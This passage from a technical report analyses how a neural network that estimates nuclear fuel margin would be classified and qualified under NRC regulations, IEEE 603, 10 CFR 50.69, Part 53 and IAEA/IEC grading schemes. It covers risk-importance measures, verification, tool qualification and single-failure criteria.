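**Reactor trip.** The ordinary case is clear, but an owner might add the network as an extra trip and keep the conventional trips in the analysis. The plant would then not rely on the network in any design basis event, because the analysis would give the same results without it. The three-part test alone would put the network outside the safety system. But its trip signal has to open the same switches as every other trip, which makes it hard to isolate from that system. It would be at least an "other auxiliary feature", and the NRC's reviewers would probably expect it to meet the full criteria.

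**Power control.** If the network overestimates the margin, the controller might raise the power when it should lower it, and safety analysts would have to show that the protection system could cope with the increase. If the network takes readings from protection sensors, designers also have to isolate the network from those sensors. Westinghouse used isolation amplifiers to do this for older control systems.

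IEEE 603 puts equipment that performs both safety and non-safety functions in the safety system. If an owner used one network for both the trip and the controller to save money, that network would have to meet the safety criteria, and the isolation would go between it and the controller.

Every simulated accident starts from an assumed margin, so a controller that keeps the plant within that margin helps to make the analysis valid before anything has gone wrong. It is unclear whether the plant therefore relies on the controller in the sense meant by the three-part test. The test concerns equipment that has to work "during and following" an event, which suggests that the plant does not. The treatment of COLSS, which tracks the margin in normal operation but is not safety-related, suggests the same. However, the definition of design basis events in 50.49 includes conditions of normal operation,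 which gives the opposite reading some support. COLSS seems the better guide because it is an existing system with almost the same function.

**Advice to operators.** In the EPR's complete loss of flow, the rods start to fall after 1.8 seconds. Nobody could read a screen and respond in that time, so the analysis cannot rely on advice from the network, though it might in a slower event. IEEE 603 makes a display part of the safety system if operators need it for a manual action that the safety function requires and that no automatic control performs. The network's display would meet this condition if, for example, the emergency procedure required operators to start a pump when the estimated margin fell below some value, and they had no other indication that they should start it.

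If operators have safety-grade instruments for the same decision, the network can stay outside the safety system. Operators might still come to trust the network more and look at it first. This habit would not affect the classification, which depends on what the safety analysis assumes operators use. An owner would have to address the habit through training and control room design.

**Sensor checking.** Many sensors' readings drift slowly from the true value, so technicians recalibrate them at intervals. The network could estimate the margin from one set of sensors and compare it with the value the protection system calculates from another. A gap that keeps growing would suggest a sensor has drifted. The network is outside the safety system if it receives its data through a one-way link and the technicians keep to their usual recalibration schedule.

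That would change if the network could remove a suspect sensor from the trip calculation. It would then help determine whether a division votes for a trip, which is a function of the sense and command features. The EPR's protection computers already contain written rules for discarding faulty detectors.

The hardest case to classify is when the owner uses the network's results to postpone calibration. Engineers choose trip setpoints that allow for how far a sensor may drift before its next check. Postponing that check makes the safety analysis depend on the network having been right, perhaps months before the accident. Read literally, the three-part test still excludes the network, because it does not have to work during the event. But if the network missed the same drift in all four divisions, every division could trip late. The second group in 50.49 includes other equipment whose failure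 could defeat a safety function, but only for failures under postulated environmental conditions, such as the heat and steam of an accident. It therefore does not cover a mistaken estimate made during normal operation. The network's class is doubtful, and owners who have wanted to monitor drift this way have had to seek the NRC's approval for the method itself.

### Drawing the line by event frequency

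All four answers depend on the list of design basis events, and the NRC's July 2026 proposal would change how designers of new plants compile it. President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 directed the agency to adopt "determinate and data-backed thresholds" where feasible, so that safety assessments focus on credible and realistic risks. In response, the NRC proposes to define design basis events in 50.2 by how often they are likely to start.

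Let *f* be the yearly frequency of an initiating event, *D* the threshold for a design basis event and *C* a lower threshold for credibility. The proposed definitions then amount to this:

| Frequency | Category |
|---|---|
| *f* ≥ *D* | Design basis event |
| *C* ≤ *f* < *D* | Beyond design basis event |
| *f* < *C* | Not considered, unless a regulation specifically requires it |

The proposed rule gives no value for *D* or *C*. It describes each threshold as one that provides an appropriate level of safety and that the NRC deems acceptable. The agency leaves the figures to a draft guide, DG-1454, which would combine initiating-event frequencies with qualitative criteria. Since these would only be guidance, an applicant could argue for a different approach. This flexibility helps with unusual designs, but a legal definition that depends on what the NRC deems acceptable is not very determinate.

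NEI 18-04, which the Nuclear Energy Institute wrote for reactors not cooled by ordinary water, gives an idea of the scale. The NRC endorsed this method in 2020. It puts design basis events between once in 100 and once in 10,000 plant-years, and beyond design basis events down to about once in two million plant-years. These figures do not apply directly to DG-1454, because NEI 18-04 uses the frequency of the whole event sequence and DG-1454 would use the frequency of the initiating event.

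A loss of all pumps followed by a failed trip is much rarer than a loss of all pumps, so designers who counted sequences could use the reliability of their equipment to move a case into a lower category. The NRC chose initiating events for a more practical reason. Calculating the frequency of sequences would typically take a full risk assessment or something similar, which Part 50 does not currently require.

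Suppose, for illustration, that *D* is once in 10,000 years. Suppose also that designers need the fuel-margin network's trip in only one accident, the seizure of a pump rotor, and estimate that this happens once in 50,000 years. The seizure would be a beyond design basis event. Because the plant would not rely on the network in any design basis event, the network would no longer be safety-related, even though neither the network nor the consequences of the accident had changed. The NRC says that plants need not handle beyond design basis events exclusively with safety-related equipment or analyse them with conservative assumptions. If the designers also needed the trip for a complete loss of flow, which AREVA expected to happen during a plant's life, the network would stay in the safety system.

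The proposed definition could also bring functions into the safety system. A new type of reactor might have a fairly frequent fault that is missing from Chapter 15. That fault would be a design basis event, and the equipment the plant relied on to withstand it could become safety-related.

Much would depend on the frequency estimates, and operating experience alone cannot supply them for rare events. If an event occurs at random with a constant frequency *f*, the chance of seeing none in *t* reactor-years is e^(−*ft*). To show with 95 percent confidence that *f* is below once in 10,000 years, analysts would need about 30,000 reactor-years without an occurrence, which is more than all the world's power reactors have accumulated. Analysts would have to draw on component data, models and expert judgement, and a modest disagreement about these could determine the class of a trip.

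The way analysts group events also affects the result. A fault that happens once in 5,000 years is above the illustrative threshold. If analysts divide it into ten equally likely versions, each happens once in 50,000 years and is below the threshold. DG-1454 would describe acceptable ways of identifying, grouping and quantifying initiating events, so its details may affect the result as much as the thresholds do.

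The definitions would be mandatory for applications under Parts 50 and 52 filed at least 180 days after the rule takes effect. The final rule is scheduled for February 2027, so this would apply from late August 2027 at the earliest. The existing requirements for station blackout and for transients without scram would not change. Owners of existing plants could ask the NRC for permission to adopt the new definitions. An owner could then argue that a particular trip no longer serves any design basis event, and propose using a neural network outside the safety system to perform it.

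## Grading functions by risk as well as by role

Regulators began dividing equipment into safety-related and other before many reactors had operated for long. With more operating experience, engineers found that this division was a poor guide to which equipment mattered most.

### Why two classes came to seem too few

Much of the evidence came from probabilistic risk assessment, which models how a plant's core could be damaged. Analysts list the faults that could start an accident, trace the equipment failures and human errors that could follow, and estimate how often each combination would occur. The core damage frequency is the sum of the frequencies of all the combinations that end in a damaged core. The NRC used such methods only for a few special problems until the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, according to its *Risk-Informed Categorization and Treatment of Structures, Systems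 and Components* (2004). The major investigations of the accident recommended wider use.

By 2005, when the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) published its *10 CFR 50.69 SSC Categorization Guideline*, every American plant had this kind of risk assessment. The assessments showed that some equipment officially classed as safety-related contributed little to safety, while some equipment outside that class contributed a lot.

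In March 1996 the operator of the South Texas Project, a nuclear plant, asked the NRC to let it apply less quality assurance (the inspections, records and audits that show equipment is sound) to safety-related items that its risk assessment ranked low. The NRC agreed in November 1997, but the operator saved less than it had hoped because replacement parts of low importance still had to meet separate rules on earthquakes, accident conditions and pressure equipment. In July 1999 the operator asked for an exemption from many of those rules, which the NRC granted in August 2001. The NRC changed its regulations in November 2004 by issuing 10 CFR 50.69, and it cites the South Texas experience as a principal reason for the change.

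### The four classes of 10 CFR 50.69

Section 50.69 keeps the safety-related class and adds a second test, which is whether the equipment performs a safety-significant function. The online Code of Federal Regulations, in eCFR's *Risk-informed categorization and treatment of structures, systems and components*, defines this as a function whose loss or degradation could significantly harm defence in depth, safety margin or risk. Defence in depth means having several layers of protection, so that safety does not depend on any one of them. Together the two tests produce four risk-informed safety classes, or RISC:

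| | Safety-related | Not safety-related |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety-significant** | RISC-1 | RISC-2 |
| **Low safety significance** | RISC-3 | RISC-4 |

For RISC-3 and RISC-4, the owner may drop many requirements that go beyond normal industrial practice. These include Appendix B, which contains the NRC's quality assurance criteria, and 10 CFR 50.49, the rule on electrical equipment in accident conditions. They also include Clauses 5.3 and 5.4 of IEEE 603-1991, which cover quality and equipment qualification (evidence that equipment will work in the conditions it has to face). In December 2025, the NRC proposed extending this relief to the same two clauses of the 2018 edition.

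The rest of IEEE 603 still applies to a RISC-3 item. If the fuel-margin network provided a RISC-3 trip, its divisions would have to be independent, and the trip would have to work after any single failure. The owner would need "reasonable confidence" that the network could perform its function in design basis conditions, and would have to inspect and test it periodically and correct faults promptly.

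RISC-2, by contrast, adds requirements. Owners must check that their treatment of this equipment supports the performance assumed in the ranking, monitor the equipment, and report events that stopped it from performing a safety-significant function. Under 50.69, owners could therefore have duties for a network outside the safety system that they would not have had under the older rules.

Of these changes, the relief from Clause 5.3 would probably matter most to a developer of learned components. IEEE 7-4.3.2, the companion standard for programmable devices, attaches most of its software development requirements to this clause, and those requirements depend on a written description of what the software should do. Section 50.69 describes the relief as covering "electrical component quality and qualification", which does not clearly cover a neural network, so an owner would be wise to ask the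 NRC whether the relief includes software.

There is also reason to hesitate before applying the relief to a network. The NRC explained in 2004 that it had created many of its special requirements because more direct measures, such as testing under accident conditions, could not show that equipment would work. Evidence about how a manufacturer designed and made a valve partly substituted for a test that nobody could run. Nobody can test a network in every condition it might meet either, so dropping the evidence about how developers built it makes sense only if its failure would do little harm.

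State officials and public interest groups considered the remaining requirements for RISC-3 equipment too weak and wanted the NRC to approve each owner's treatment of that equipment in advance. The NRC declined. It approves the owner's method for ranking equipment but leaves the treatment to the owner, subject to inspection. Some commenters on the other side cited data showing that commercial and safety-related equipment fail at similar rates. The NRC did not accept this claim either, because it depended on a single study that the agency had not formally reviewed.

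The agency also disagreed with companies that thought occasionally starting a pump or moving a valve was enough to show that it could work in an accident. Operating experience had shown otherwise. Similarly, a network's sensible estimates during normal operation are weak evidence of what it would do when a pump seizes.

Section 50.69 is voluntary, and an operating plant needs a licence amendment to use it. The owner must rank whole systems, so it could not rank the network without ranking the rest of the protection system. Under the NEI method, if a system's function is safety-significant, every component that supports the function is initially ranked as safety-significant too. Engineers can then argue for a lower ranking for individual components. Reactor trip is among the most safety-significant functions, so a trip network would probably reach RISC-3 only if other trips covered the same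 faults.

### Three grades for digital systems

NRC reviewers use a simpler version of this scheme when they examine digital equipment. The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) explains how they should judge an applicant's protection against common-cause failure from hidden design defects. The amount of analysis they expect depends on which of three grades the system has.

| Grade | What belongs in it | What reviewers expect |
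|---|---|---|
| High | Safety-related systems that perform safety-significant functions | A detailed analysis of whether the plant could cope if one defect disabled every division |
| Lower | Safety-related systems whose functions are not safety-significant, and other systems whose functions are | An analysis that can rely on a qualitative argument that failure is unlikely |
| Lowest | Systems outside both groups | Possibly just an analysis showing that failure would not defeat a safety function or create a condition the plant could not reasonably handle |

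The NRC illustrates the difference with a reactor trip system and a control room chiller. Both are safety-related, but if the chiller fails, operators have other ways to control the room's temperature and can shut down the plant if necessary. They have much less time to respond if the trip system fails.

The middle grade combines the equivalents of RISC-2 and RISC-3, and is close to the intermediate class that IEEE 603 lacks. The qualitative argument depends on the system's design features, the quality of the design process and any relevant operating experience. The NRC says that good operating experience can sometimes make up for uncertainty about the other two. A new neural network would have no operating experience, while one that had run for years in an advisory role might have some, but only for the conditions it had encountered.

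Reviewers assign the grades mainly from lists of characteristics and don't need calculated risk figures. Applicants may use a risk assessment to argue that a system matters less than the lists indicate, and reviewers consider these arguments case by case. One listed characteristic is that a system can directly change the reactor's power and its failure could start an accident or damage a barrier such as the fuel cladding. This probably puts the power controller in the middle grade even if a risk assessment ranks it low.

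Reviewers should assess linked systems by the methods suited to the most important one. A system in the lowest grade can skip the detailed analysis only if it has no connection to a more important system. A neural network that advises operators or checks sensors would probably take data from the protection system, so a plant owner would want to know whether a strictly one-way link counts as a connection.

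According to the NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Standard Review Plan*, one commenter wanted to limit this guidance to safety-significant digital safety systems, such as those for reactor trip, and leave out less important equipment. NRC staff kept the three grades and added a footnote explaining that they followed the agency's 2018 plan for dealing with digital common-cause failure.

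### Part 53 and graded quality assurance

Part 53 sets safety grades for equipment in the licensing rule itself. Under 10 CFR 53.020, equipment is "safety-related" if it warrants special treatment and the plant relies on it to meet the rule's safety criteria for design basis accidents. A middle class, "non-safety-related but safety-significant", covers other equipment that warrants special treatment and either provides adequate defence in depth or performs risk-significant functions. Everything else is "non-safety-significant". The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), lists the division between the upper two classes among the rule's most noteworthy features.

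The class determines how much of Appendix B applies. eCFR's *Safety categorization and special treatments* requires safety-related equipment to meet the applicable quality assurance requirements in the appendix. For the middle class, designers select the requirements they need to address performance, reliability or uncertainty. A learned component would add considerable uncertainty, so they might still need to select many of them.

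Suppose a designer adds the fuel-margin network as an extra trip but shows that the plant can withstand every design basis accident without it. Under IEEE 603, the trip is awkward to classify because it shares switches with the safety system. Under Part 53, it could belong to the middle class as part of the plant's defence in depth, although the designer would still have to show that it could not interfere with the other trips. However, Part 53 has no equivalent of RISC-3, so if the plant relies on the network in a design basis accident, there is no separate class for it when the risk is low.

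Designers do not have to produce a full probabilistic risk assessment either. *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*, by another law firm, Beveridge & Diamond, explains that they may use other systematic risk evaluations instead of such an assessment or alongside it, if the reasoning is comparable. This could help a designer who has no defensible failure probability for a network, though the NRC's reviewers would still want to know what happens when the network is wrong.

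In July 2026 the NRC proposed to grade quality assurance for Part 50 plants as well. Appendix T would be a voluntary alternative to Appendix B for applicants that meet certain conditions. According to the NRC, it would give explicit direction on matching quality assurance to each item's contribution to safety and risk, and would use terms and methods from other industries. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) links the proposal to concerns about how well Appendix B fits modern practice.

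Applicants can already grade under Appendix B, as the South Texas Project showed in 1997, so one effect of the change would be that they no longer have to work out the method themselves. The NRC would also stop overseeing suppliers in some cases. If those included the fuel-margin network, its supplier might be a software company with no other nuclear business. Such a company would find the work easier to take on, but the NRC might have less opportunity to examine how the company chose the training data.

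### The international categories

Many other countries grade functions with guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the IEC. The IAEA's safety guide SSG-30 considers three things: how bad the consequences would be if the function failed, how often the plant is likely to need it, and how much it contributes to bringing the plant under control. In outline, the categories are these:

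| Purpose of the function | High severity | Medium severity | Low severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring the plant to a controlled state after an expected disturbance or a design basis accident | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reach and keep a safe state afterwards | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Limit the consequences of conditions worse than a design basis accident | 2 or 3 | None | None |

Severity is high if failure could exceed the limits for design basis accidents, medium if it could exceed only the stricter limits for expected disturbances, and low if the worst result would be excessive doses to workers. In a controlled state, the plant is stable and the fuel is being cooled, but more work may be needed to reach a lasting safe state. A function needed only for that later work can therefore have a lower category than the trip, whereas the American three-part test would make both safety-related.

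Category 3 also includes functions that keep the plant within its normal operating range and so reduce how often the reactor must trip. The fuel-margin network would belong in this category if it controlled power.

IEC 61226 applies a similar approach to instruments, controls and electrical power. The IEC has traditionally described the standard's three categories by role. Category A functions have a principal role in preventing design basis events from leading to unacceptable consequences. Category B functions complement Category A functions, and Category C functions have an auxiliary or indirect role.

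The category affects how developers must write the software. IEC 60880 covers software for Category A functions, and the less demanding IEC 62138 covers Categories B and C. A designer working to IEC standards could propose a learned component for a Category C function and meet lighter requirements while still following a nuclear safety standard. IEEE 603 has no equivalent lower category. However, IEC 62138 calls for a specification of what the software should do, so a lower category would reduce the problem of the missing specification but not remove it.

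Both international schemes grade a function mainly by its purpose and the consequences of its failure, with risk assessment as a supplement. An engineer can usually assign a category without knowing how often the equipment will fail.

### The fuel-margin network in each scheme

The table gives the most likely grade for each of the network's four roles. These grades apply if the plant relies on the network in the trip role and has a conventional protection system in the other three. "Middle class" means non-safety-related but safety-significant.

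| Use of the network | 10 CFR 50.69 | BTP 7-19 | Part 53 | IEC 61226 | SSG-30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trips the reactor | RISC-1, or RISC-3 if other trips leave it with little significance | High | Safety-related | A | 1 |
| Controls power | RISC-4, or RISC-2 if its errors add enough to risk | Lower | Non-safety-significant or middle class | C | 3 |
| Advises operators | RISC-4, or RISC-2 if an important action depends on it | Lowest | Non-safety-significant | C or none | 3 or none |
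| Checks sensors for drift | RISC-4, or RISC-2 if late trips could result from its errors | Lowest, or lower if it replaces calibration | Non-safety-significant or middle class | C or none | 3 or none |

The schemes agree about the trip and differ most about the controller. The IAEA and IEC give the controller a modest grade because of its function, while BTP 7-19 does so because the controller can change the reactor's power. Under 50.69, its grade depends more on a plant-specific calculation.

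A graded scheme also handles postponed calibration better than the three-part test, which leaves the network's class in doubt. If missed drift could significantly reduce safety margins, the function is safety-significant under 50.69 or BTP 7-19. The network could then get extra attention without becoming safety-related.

### Two measures of importance

The 50.69 ranking starts with two numbers from the plant's risk assessment. Let CDF(*p*) be the core damage frequency when a component fails with probability *p* each time the plant needs it.

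Fussell-Vesely importance is the share of the core damage frequency that comes from accidents in which the component fails:

F-V = [CDF(*p*) − CDF(0)] ÷ CDF(*p*)

Risk achievement worth is the factor by which the core damage frequency would rise if the component always failed:

RAW = CDF(1) ÷ CDF(*p*)

Fussell-Vesely importance (F-V) and risk achievement worth (RAW) can give very different results. A reliable component with no backup can have a small F-V, because it seldom fails, and a very large RAW. An unreliable component with several backups may have a RAW close to 1.

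In the NEI guideline, NEI 00-04, a component is a candidate for the safety-significant group if it exceeds any of three thresholds:

- a total F-V above 0.005, counting all the ways the component can fail
- a RAW above 2 for any failure of the component alone
- a RAW above 20 for any common-cause failure that includes it

The third threshold is higher because it covers the loss of several components at once. Analysts apply the thresholds to the frequency of both core damage and large early releases of radioactivity. The NRC accepted the method in a trial regulatory guide.

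NEI gives the example of a valve with six modelled failures. None has an F-V above 0.005, but their F-V values add up to 0.01082. The highest RAW for the valve alone is only 1.7, while a common-cause failure of all three valves in its group has a RAW of 54. The valve is therefore a candidate on two of the three grounds, both of which an analyst would miss by looking only at individual failures.

Now suppose that the fuel-margin network provides a trip at a plant where other trips cover most faults. For illustration, let the core damage frequency per year be

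CDF(*p*) = 0.00001 + 0.000008*p*

The first term is the risk from accidents in which the network makes no difference. The second covers accidents that would damage the core only if the network failed. Such accidents would occur eight times in a million years.

| *p* | Core damage frequency per year | F-V | RAW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.000010008 | 0.0008 | 1.80 |
| 0.005 | 0.00001004 | 0.0040 | 1.79 |
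| 0.01 | 0.00001008 | 0.0079 | 1.79 |

The network is below every threshold if it fails once in a thousand demands, but if it fails once in a hundred, its F-V is over the limit and it becomes a candidate for RISC-1. It crosses the limit at a *p* of about 0.0063, or roughly one failure in 160 demands. The hardware, the weights and the network's role in the plant are the same in both cases, so the grade depends entirely on the failure probability the analyst enters.

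An analyst can usually find that probability for a pump in records of similar pumps, but no such records exist for a new network, and it is hard to say how far testing could supply a figure. An owner who wants the lighter treatment of RISC-3 also has an incentive to choose the more favourable number.

### When nobody knows the failure probability

The example slightly overstates the problem. RAW barely changes between the rows because it depends mainly on what the plant would lose if the network always failed. If the network were the only protection against a fairly common fault, its RAW would be high enough to make it safety-significant at any plausible *p*.

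For a component with a single modelled failure, a RAW of 2 or less guarantees an F-V of 0.005 or less as long as the unknown failure probability *p* is below about 0.005. The owner would then only have to show that the network fails less than once in 200 demands, and the exact figure would not affect the initial ranking.

If all four divisions run the same network, its errors are common-cause failures and the RAW threshold is 20. A failure with a RAW just under 20 exceeds the F-V limit once *p* is above about 0.00026, or one in 3,800 demands. The grade then depends much more on the unknown probability, so the owner has to know it much more precisely.

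NEI's method addresses this kind of uncertainty with sensitivity studies. In one, analysts raise every common-cause failure probability to its 95th percentile, the value they think it has only a 5 percent chance of exceeding. If a plant has no ranges of its own, NEI suggests borrowing them from other plants' assessments, and reports that such ranges are usually fairly narrow. This is reasonable for valves, but there may be no ranges to borrow for a learned component, in which case analysts would be guessing both the failure probability and its 95th percentile.

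Another study multiplies the failure probabilities of all the low-ranked equipment by the same factor, for example between 3 and 5, to see how much total risk rises. If the analyst had assumed 0.001 for the fuel-margin network, a factor of 5 would give 0.005, still too low to change the grade. If the true value were 0.01, the study would not have tested a probability high enough to show that the network belonged in the higher class.

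That error would add little risk. Raising the network's failure probability from 0.001 to 0.01 increases the core damage frequency by only 0.7 percent, or about seven in a hundred million per year. The NRC's general guidance on risk-informed changes treats increases below one in a million per year as very small. If the network failed every time, however, the increase would be about eight in a million per year. The consequences of a wrong grade therefore depend on how far off the estimate was, and an unfamiliar condition that the network always gets wrong would be closer to failing every time than to a tenfold error.

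A better safeguard is the separate review of defence in depth, which needs no failure probability. When the calculations rank a safety-related item low, NEI's reviewers assume that it and any identical low-ranked items in the system do not work. They then check that other equipment can still perform the key safety functions. For the fuel-margin network, they would assume that all four copies had failed. If other equipment could not perform those functions, the network would stay in RISC-1.

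The review has a limitation for learned components, because a wrong output may be worse than no output. If a sensor-checking network stops working, technicians notice and go back to calibrating by hand. If it wrongly reports that all the sensors are accurate, they postpone the calibration. Reviewers would have to consider both kinds of failure.

A panel of people who know the plant makes the final decision. Section 50.69 requires the panel to have expertise in risk assessment, safety analysis, plant operation, design engineering and system engineering. NEI calls for at least five members and a consensus process, though a simple majority is enough for the final decision. The panel can raise a low-ranked item to the safety-significant group. It cannot lower an item that the process has properly ranked as significant, but it can send an evaluation back if the analysts left something out. Sending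 evaluations back is useful here because risk assessments may not explicitly model some equipment, and NEI gives instrumentation and control systems as an example.

The panel's required expertise does not include machine learning, although the panel may call in consultants. Its members could judge how the plant would cope without the network far better than how often the network would fail. Sensible members would probably concentrate on how the plant would cope and treat any failure probability with suspicion.

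If there is no agreed failure probability for a network, its category depends on whether it is already classified as safety-related. NEI's guideline keeps safety-related equipment in RISC-1 unless somebody can justify moving it to RISC-3, so a trip network without that evidence remains subject to the full requirements. The guideline has no similar presumption for other equipment. A power controller with an optimistic failure probability could end up in RISC-4 unless an analyst or a panel member challenged the number.

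## What the safety-system criteria ask, and what a trained network can supply

If a plant relies on the fuel-margin network to trip the reactor, the network is part of the safety system and must meet IEEE 603. Suppose each of the four protection divisions runs its own copy of the frozen network, using readings from its own sensors, and votes for a trip when the estimated DNBR falls below a setpoint.

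IEEE 603-1991 does not deal directly with computers. Its companion, IEEE 7-4.3.2, adds criteria for programmable digital devices, which IEEE (2016) defines as devices that rely on software instructions or programmable logic. This definition covers the network whether it runs on an ordinary processor or is built into a logic chip. The NRC endorsed the 2016 edition, with some exceptions and clarifications, in Revision 4 of Regulatory Guide 1.152, issued in July 2023. A draft of that revision, the NRC's *Criteria for Programmable Digital Devices in Safety-Related Systems of Nuclear Power Plants* (2022), sets out what the staff would add to the standard. The draft does not mention machine learning, so applying it to a network takes some interpretation.

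### Four meanings of "predictable"

Engineers want safety software to be predictable, and the word can cover four separate properties:

1. The software gives the same output whenever it receives the same input.
2. Someone has written down completely what it should do.
3. Someone can verify that it does what the written requirement calls for.
4. It stays unchanged while it is in service.

| Function | Same output for same input | Complete written requirement | Verifiable against the requirement | Unchanged in service |
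|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump-speed trip | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conventional DNBR calculation | Yes | Yes, if the engineers did their job | Yes, with a lot of work | Yes |
| Frozen fuel-margin network | Yes | Usually not | Only in part | Yes |
| Network that keeps learning | Only between updates | Usually not | Only the version tested | No |

A frozen network usually lacks a complete written requirement because its developers supply examples and let the training program determine the outputs for inputs between them. They could try to write one, for instance by requiring the estimate to be within 5 percent of the value from a named reference simulation for every combination of readings within stated ranges. Anyone with the simulation could then work out which answers are acceptable.

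The difficulty would then be verification. Nobody can run the simulation for every combination of readings, and a network that is within 5 percent at a million test points may be less accurate between them. Statistical testing and formal proof can reduce this uncertainty, but both have limits.

The developers of the fuel-margin network still have an easier testing problem than most AI developers. *Software and systems engineering*, a 2020 technical report on testing AI from two international standards bodies, describes the main challenge as the test oracle problem, the difficulty of determining what result to expect. Someone testing a DNBR estimate can get the expected result from a simulation, provided the simulation is correct.

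Verification checks that each stage of development correctly carried out the one before it, while validation checks that the finished system does its job. In *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Muhlheim, Ramuhalli and colleagues (2023) point out that engineers may be able to validate some AI systems without being able to verify any part of them. The fuel-margin network is close to this case, because testers can compare its estimates with the simulation, but no design document gives the correct value of any individual weight.

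Not everything that regulators call AI has this problem. Muhlheim and colleagues count expert systems as AI, and a system of this kind, which applies rules that people wrote, could have all four properties.

### The documented design basis

Clause 4 of IEEE 603 requires designers to document the design basis of each safety system, including the events the system must handle, the quantities it monitors, the limit for each quantity, and the conditions in which it has to work. Under the NRC's *Appendix 7.1-C Guidance for Evaluation of Conformance to IEEE Std. 603* (2007), which is written for the agency's reviewers, a design basis should be complete, consistent, correct, unambiguous, and traceable to documents such as the safety analysis. It should also help reviewers set criteria for verifying the system.

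Much of this concerns the plant, so an owner can write it as easily for the network as for a conventional calculation. For example, the loss of all coolant pumps is one of the events, DNBR is the quantity to protect, and the limit and the time available come from the safety analysis.

The design basis gives the developers an agreed list of the situations their product must handle, which most builders of neural networks lack. Clause 4.4 covers the ranges and rates of change of the measured quantities until the protective action is finished. If a seized pump is on the list of events, those ranges include reversed flow. A reviewer could then ask to see reversed flow in the training data, and its absence would be an obvious defect.

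Clause 4.6 might be harder to meet. It requires designers to identify the minimum number and location of sensors for quantities that vary from place to place, and DNBR varies from rod to rod. The EPR uses 72 neutron detectors for this reason, while the small network described earlier has six inputs. If a control rod drops by accident, the power can shift towards another part of the core while the overall readings change little. Two cores could then produce the same six readings but have different margins, and no formula using only those readings could be right about both. The designers would have to give the network readings from more detectors, because more training on the same six inputs would not fix this.

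The NRC also expects the design basis to contain enough information for engineers to carry out the detailed design. With a network, much of that information is in the training examples. But two networks trained on the same examples from different random starting weights may both fit every example well and still disagree about conditions between the examples. Reviewers could not tell from the data alone which network the designers were supposed to produce.

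### Software quality

Clause 5.3 of IEEE 603 calls for a quality assurance programme, and IEEE 7-4.3.2 adds requirements for software development, tools, verification and validation, independent checking, configuration management and project risk. The NRC's *Appendix 7.1-D* (2015), a draft guide for reviewers based on the 2003 edition of IEEE 7-4.3.2, lists about a dozen plans that a project should cover. Reviewers also expect requirements specifications, design specifications, code listings and test results.

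A developer could produce all of these for the network, but some would reveal little. The program that runs a trained network would fit on a page or two, and an independent team could verify it against an exact requirement. With different weights, the same program would run a network that recognises handwriting. Verifying the program is necessary, but everything specific to the reactor is in the 4,673 numbers it reads from memory.

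Some conventional practices, such as configuration management, carry over well to trained networks. Developers can place the training data, training program, starting weights and finished network under configuration management so that another team could rebuild the network and get the same result. This would show where the weights came from, but not whether they work well.

Software tools are a bigger obstacle. Under the standard, developers can show that a tool is suitable by validating the tool itself or by using it so that later verification and validation will catch its mistakes. According to the NRC, developers who cannot show that they would catch defects a tool introduces or misses should develop the tool as safety-related software too.

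The program that trains the network is a tool in this sense, and so is the simulation that supplies the correct margins. Developers usually train networks with large open-source libraries that were not written to nuclear standards. Suppose a fault in such a library made the finished network slightly overestimate the margin when two pumps slow down together. Ordinary tests might not reveal the fault, because the training program would still run normally and the average error would still be small. The developers would have to test the network thoroughly enough to catch errors of this kind, or write a training program to the same standard as the trip itself. The second option is more practical than it may seem if the network is small, because the mathematics of training is not complicated. The NRC may already have reviewed the simulation for use in the plant's safety analysis, which would help.

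The appendix also warns reviewers to consider what any quality metric measures. The usual metric for a network is its average error on examples held back from training. That average can be low even when the error is large in the rare accidents that a trip is meant to handle.

The same appendix defines robustness as the ability to function correctly despite invalid inputs, stressful conditions, or some violation of the assumptions in the specification. In a conventional program, a programmer who anticipates a negative flow reading can write a rule to reject it. A network contains no such rule, so the designers would need to add coded checks that screen its inputs.

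### System integrity

Clause 5.5 requires a safety system to perform its functions under the full range of conditions in its design basis. In the draft of Regulatory Guide 1.152, NRC staff add that the system should work predictably and repeatably. A system is repeatable if it gives the same output for the same input and system properties, including internal and external conditions.

A frozen network can satisfy this, with a little care. On some parallel hardware, the order in which the processor adds numbers can vary from run to run and change the last digits of the result. This tiny difference could change the vote of a division whose estimate is right at the setpoint. Designers can avoid the problem by fixing the order of the additions or by using whole-number arithmetic.

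The staff's definition of "predictable" calls for more than the same outputs for the same inputs. It also refers to "known relationships among the controlled system states and required responses to those states". On a lenient reading, the relationships are known because anyone can calculate the network's output from its weights. On a stricter reading, someone must have stated the required response to each state, so the definition also calls for a complete written requirement. The stricter reading seems closer to the rule's purpose, since a consistently wrong output is of no use to a plant. An applicant would want to agree with NRC staff on which reading applies before spending much money.

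The network's one clear advantage is a nearly constant running time, because it performs the same 4,544 multiplications whatever the readings. A conventional calculation that repeats a step until the answer settles can take longer in unusual conditions. Designers would therefore find it easier to guarantee a response time for the network, which matters because a loss of flow leaves very little time for a trip.

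The draft guide describes self-diagnostics and watchdog timers for detecting faults. A watchdog is a separate device that monitors a regular signal from the processor. If the signal stops, the watchdog puts the system's output into a predetermined safe state, which for a trip would normally be a vote to shut down. A watchdog would work for a processor running the network, and a routine memory check would detect a corrupted weight. However, neither would detect a falsely reassuring margin that a healthy processor calculated from conditions absent from the network's training data.

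Designers could catch this by adding a check for unfamiliar inputs. The draft guide says that self-diagnostic features should not add complexity to the safety system, which limits the choice of check. Comparing each reading with its range in the training data would be simple enough. A second network trained to recognise unfamiliar combinations probably would not be, and it would also need to be verified.

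### Failures, voting and the end of a trip

Under Clause 5.1, no single failure within the safety system may prevent a protective action. The network's four copies provide the same redundancy as four conventional computers, so one broken processor would not prevent a trip.

If every copy of the network receives readings from all four divisions, one stuck sensor could distort all four estimates. This could violate the criterion even if all four computers work correctly. Designers must therefore either limit each copy to its own division's sensors or show that every copy can tolerate a false reading. A developer could include stuck sensors in the training data, but a written rule that rejects a bad reading is easier to verify.

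Identical copies also share their errors, but Clause 5.16 covers this kind of common-cause failure separately.

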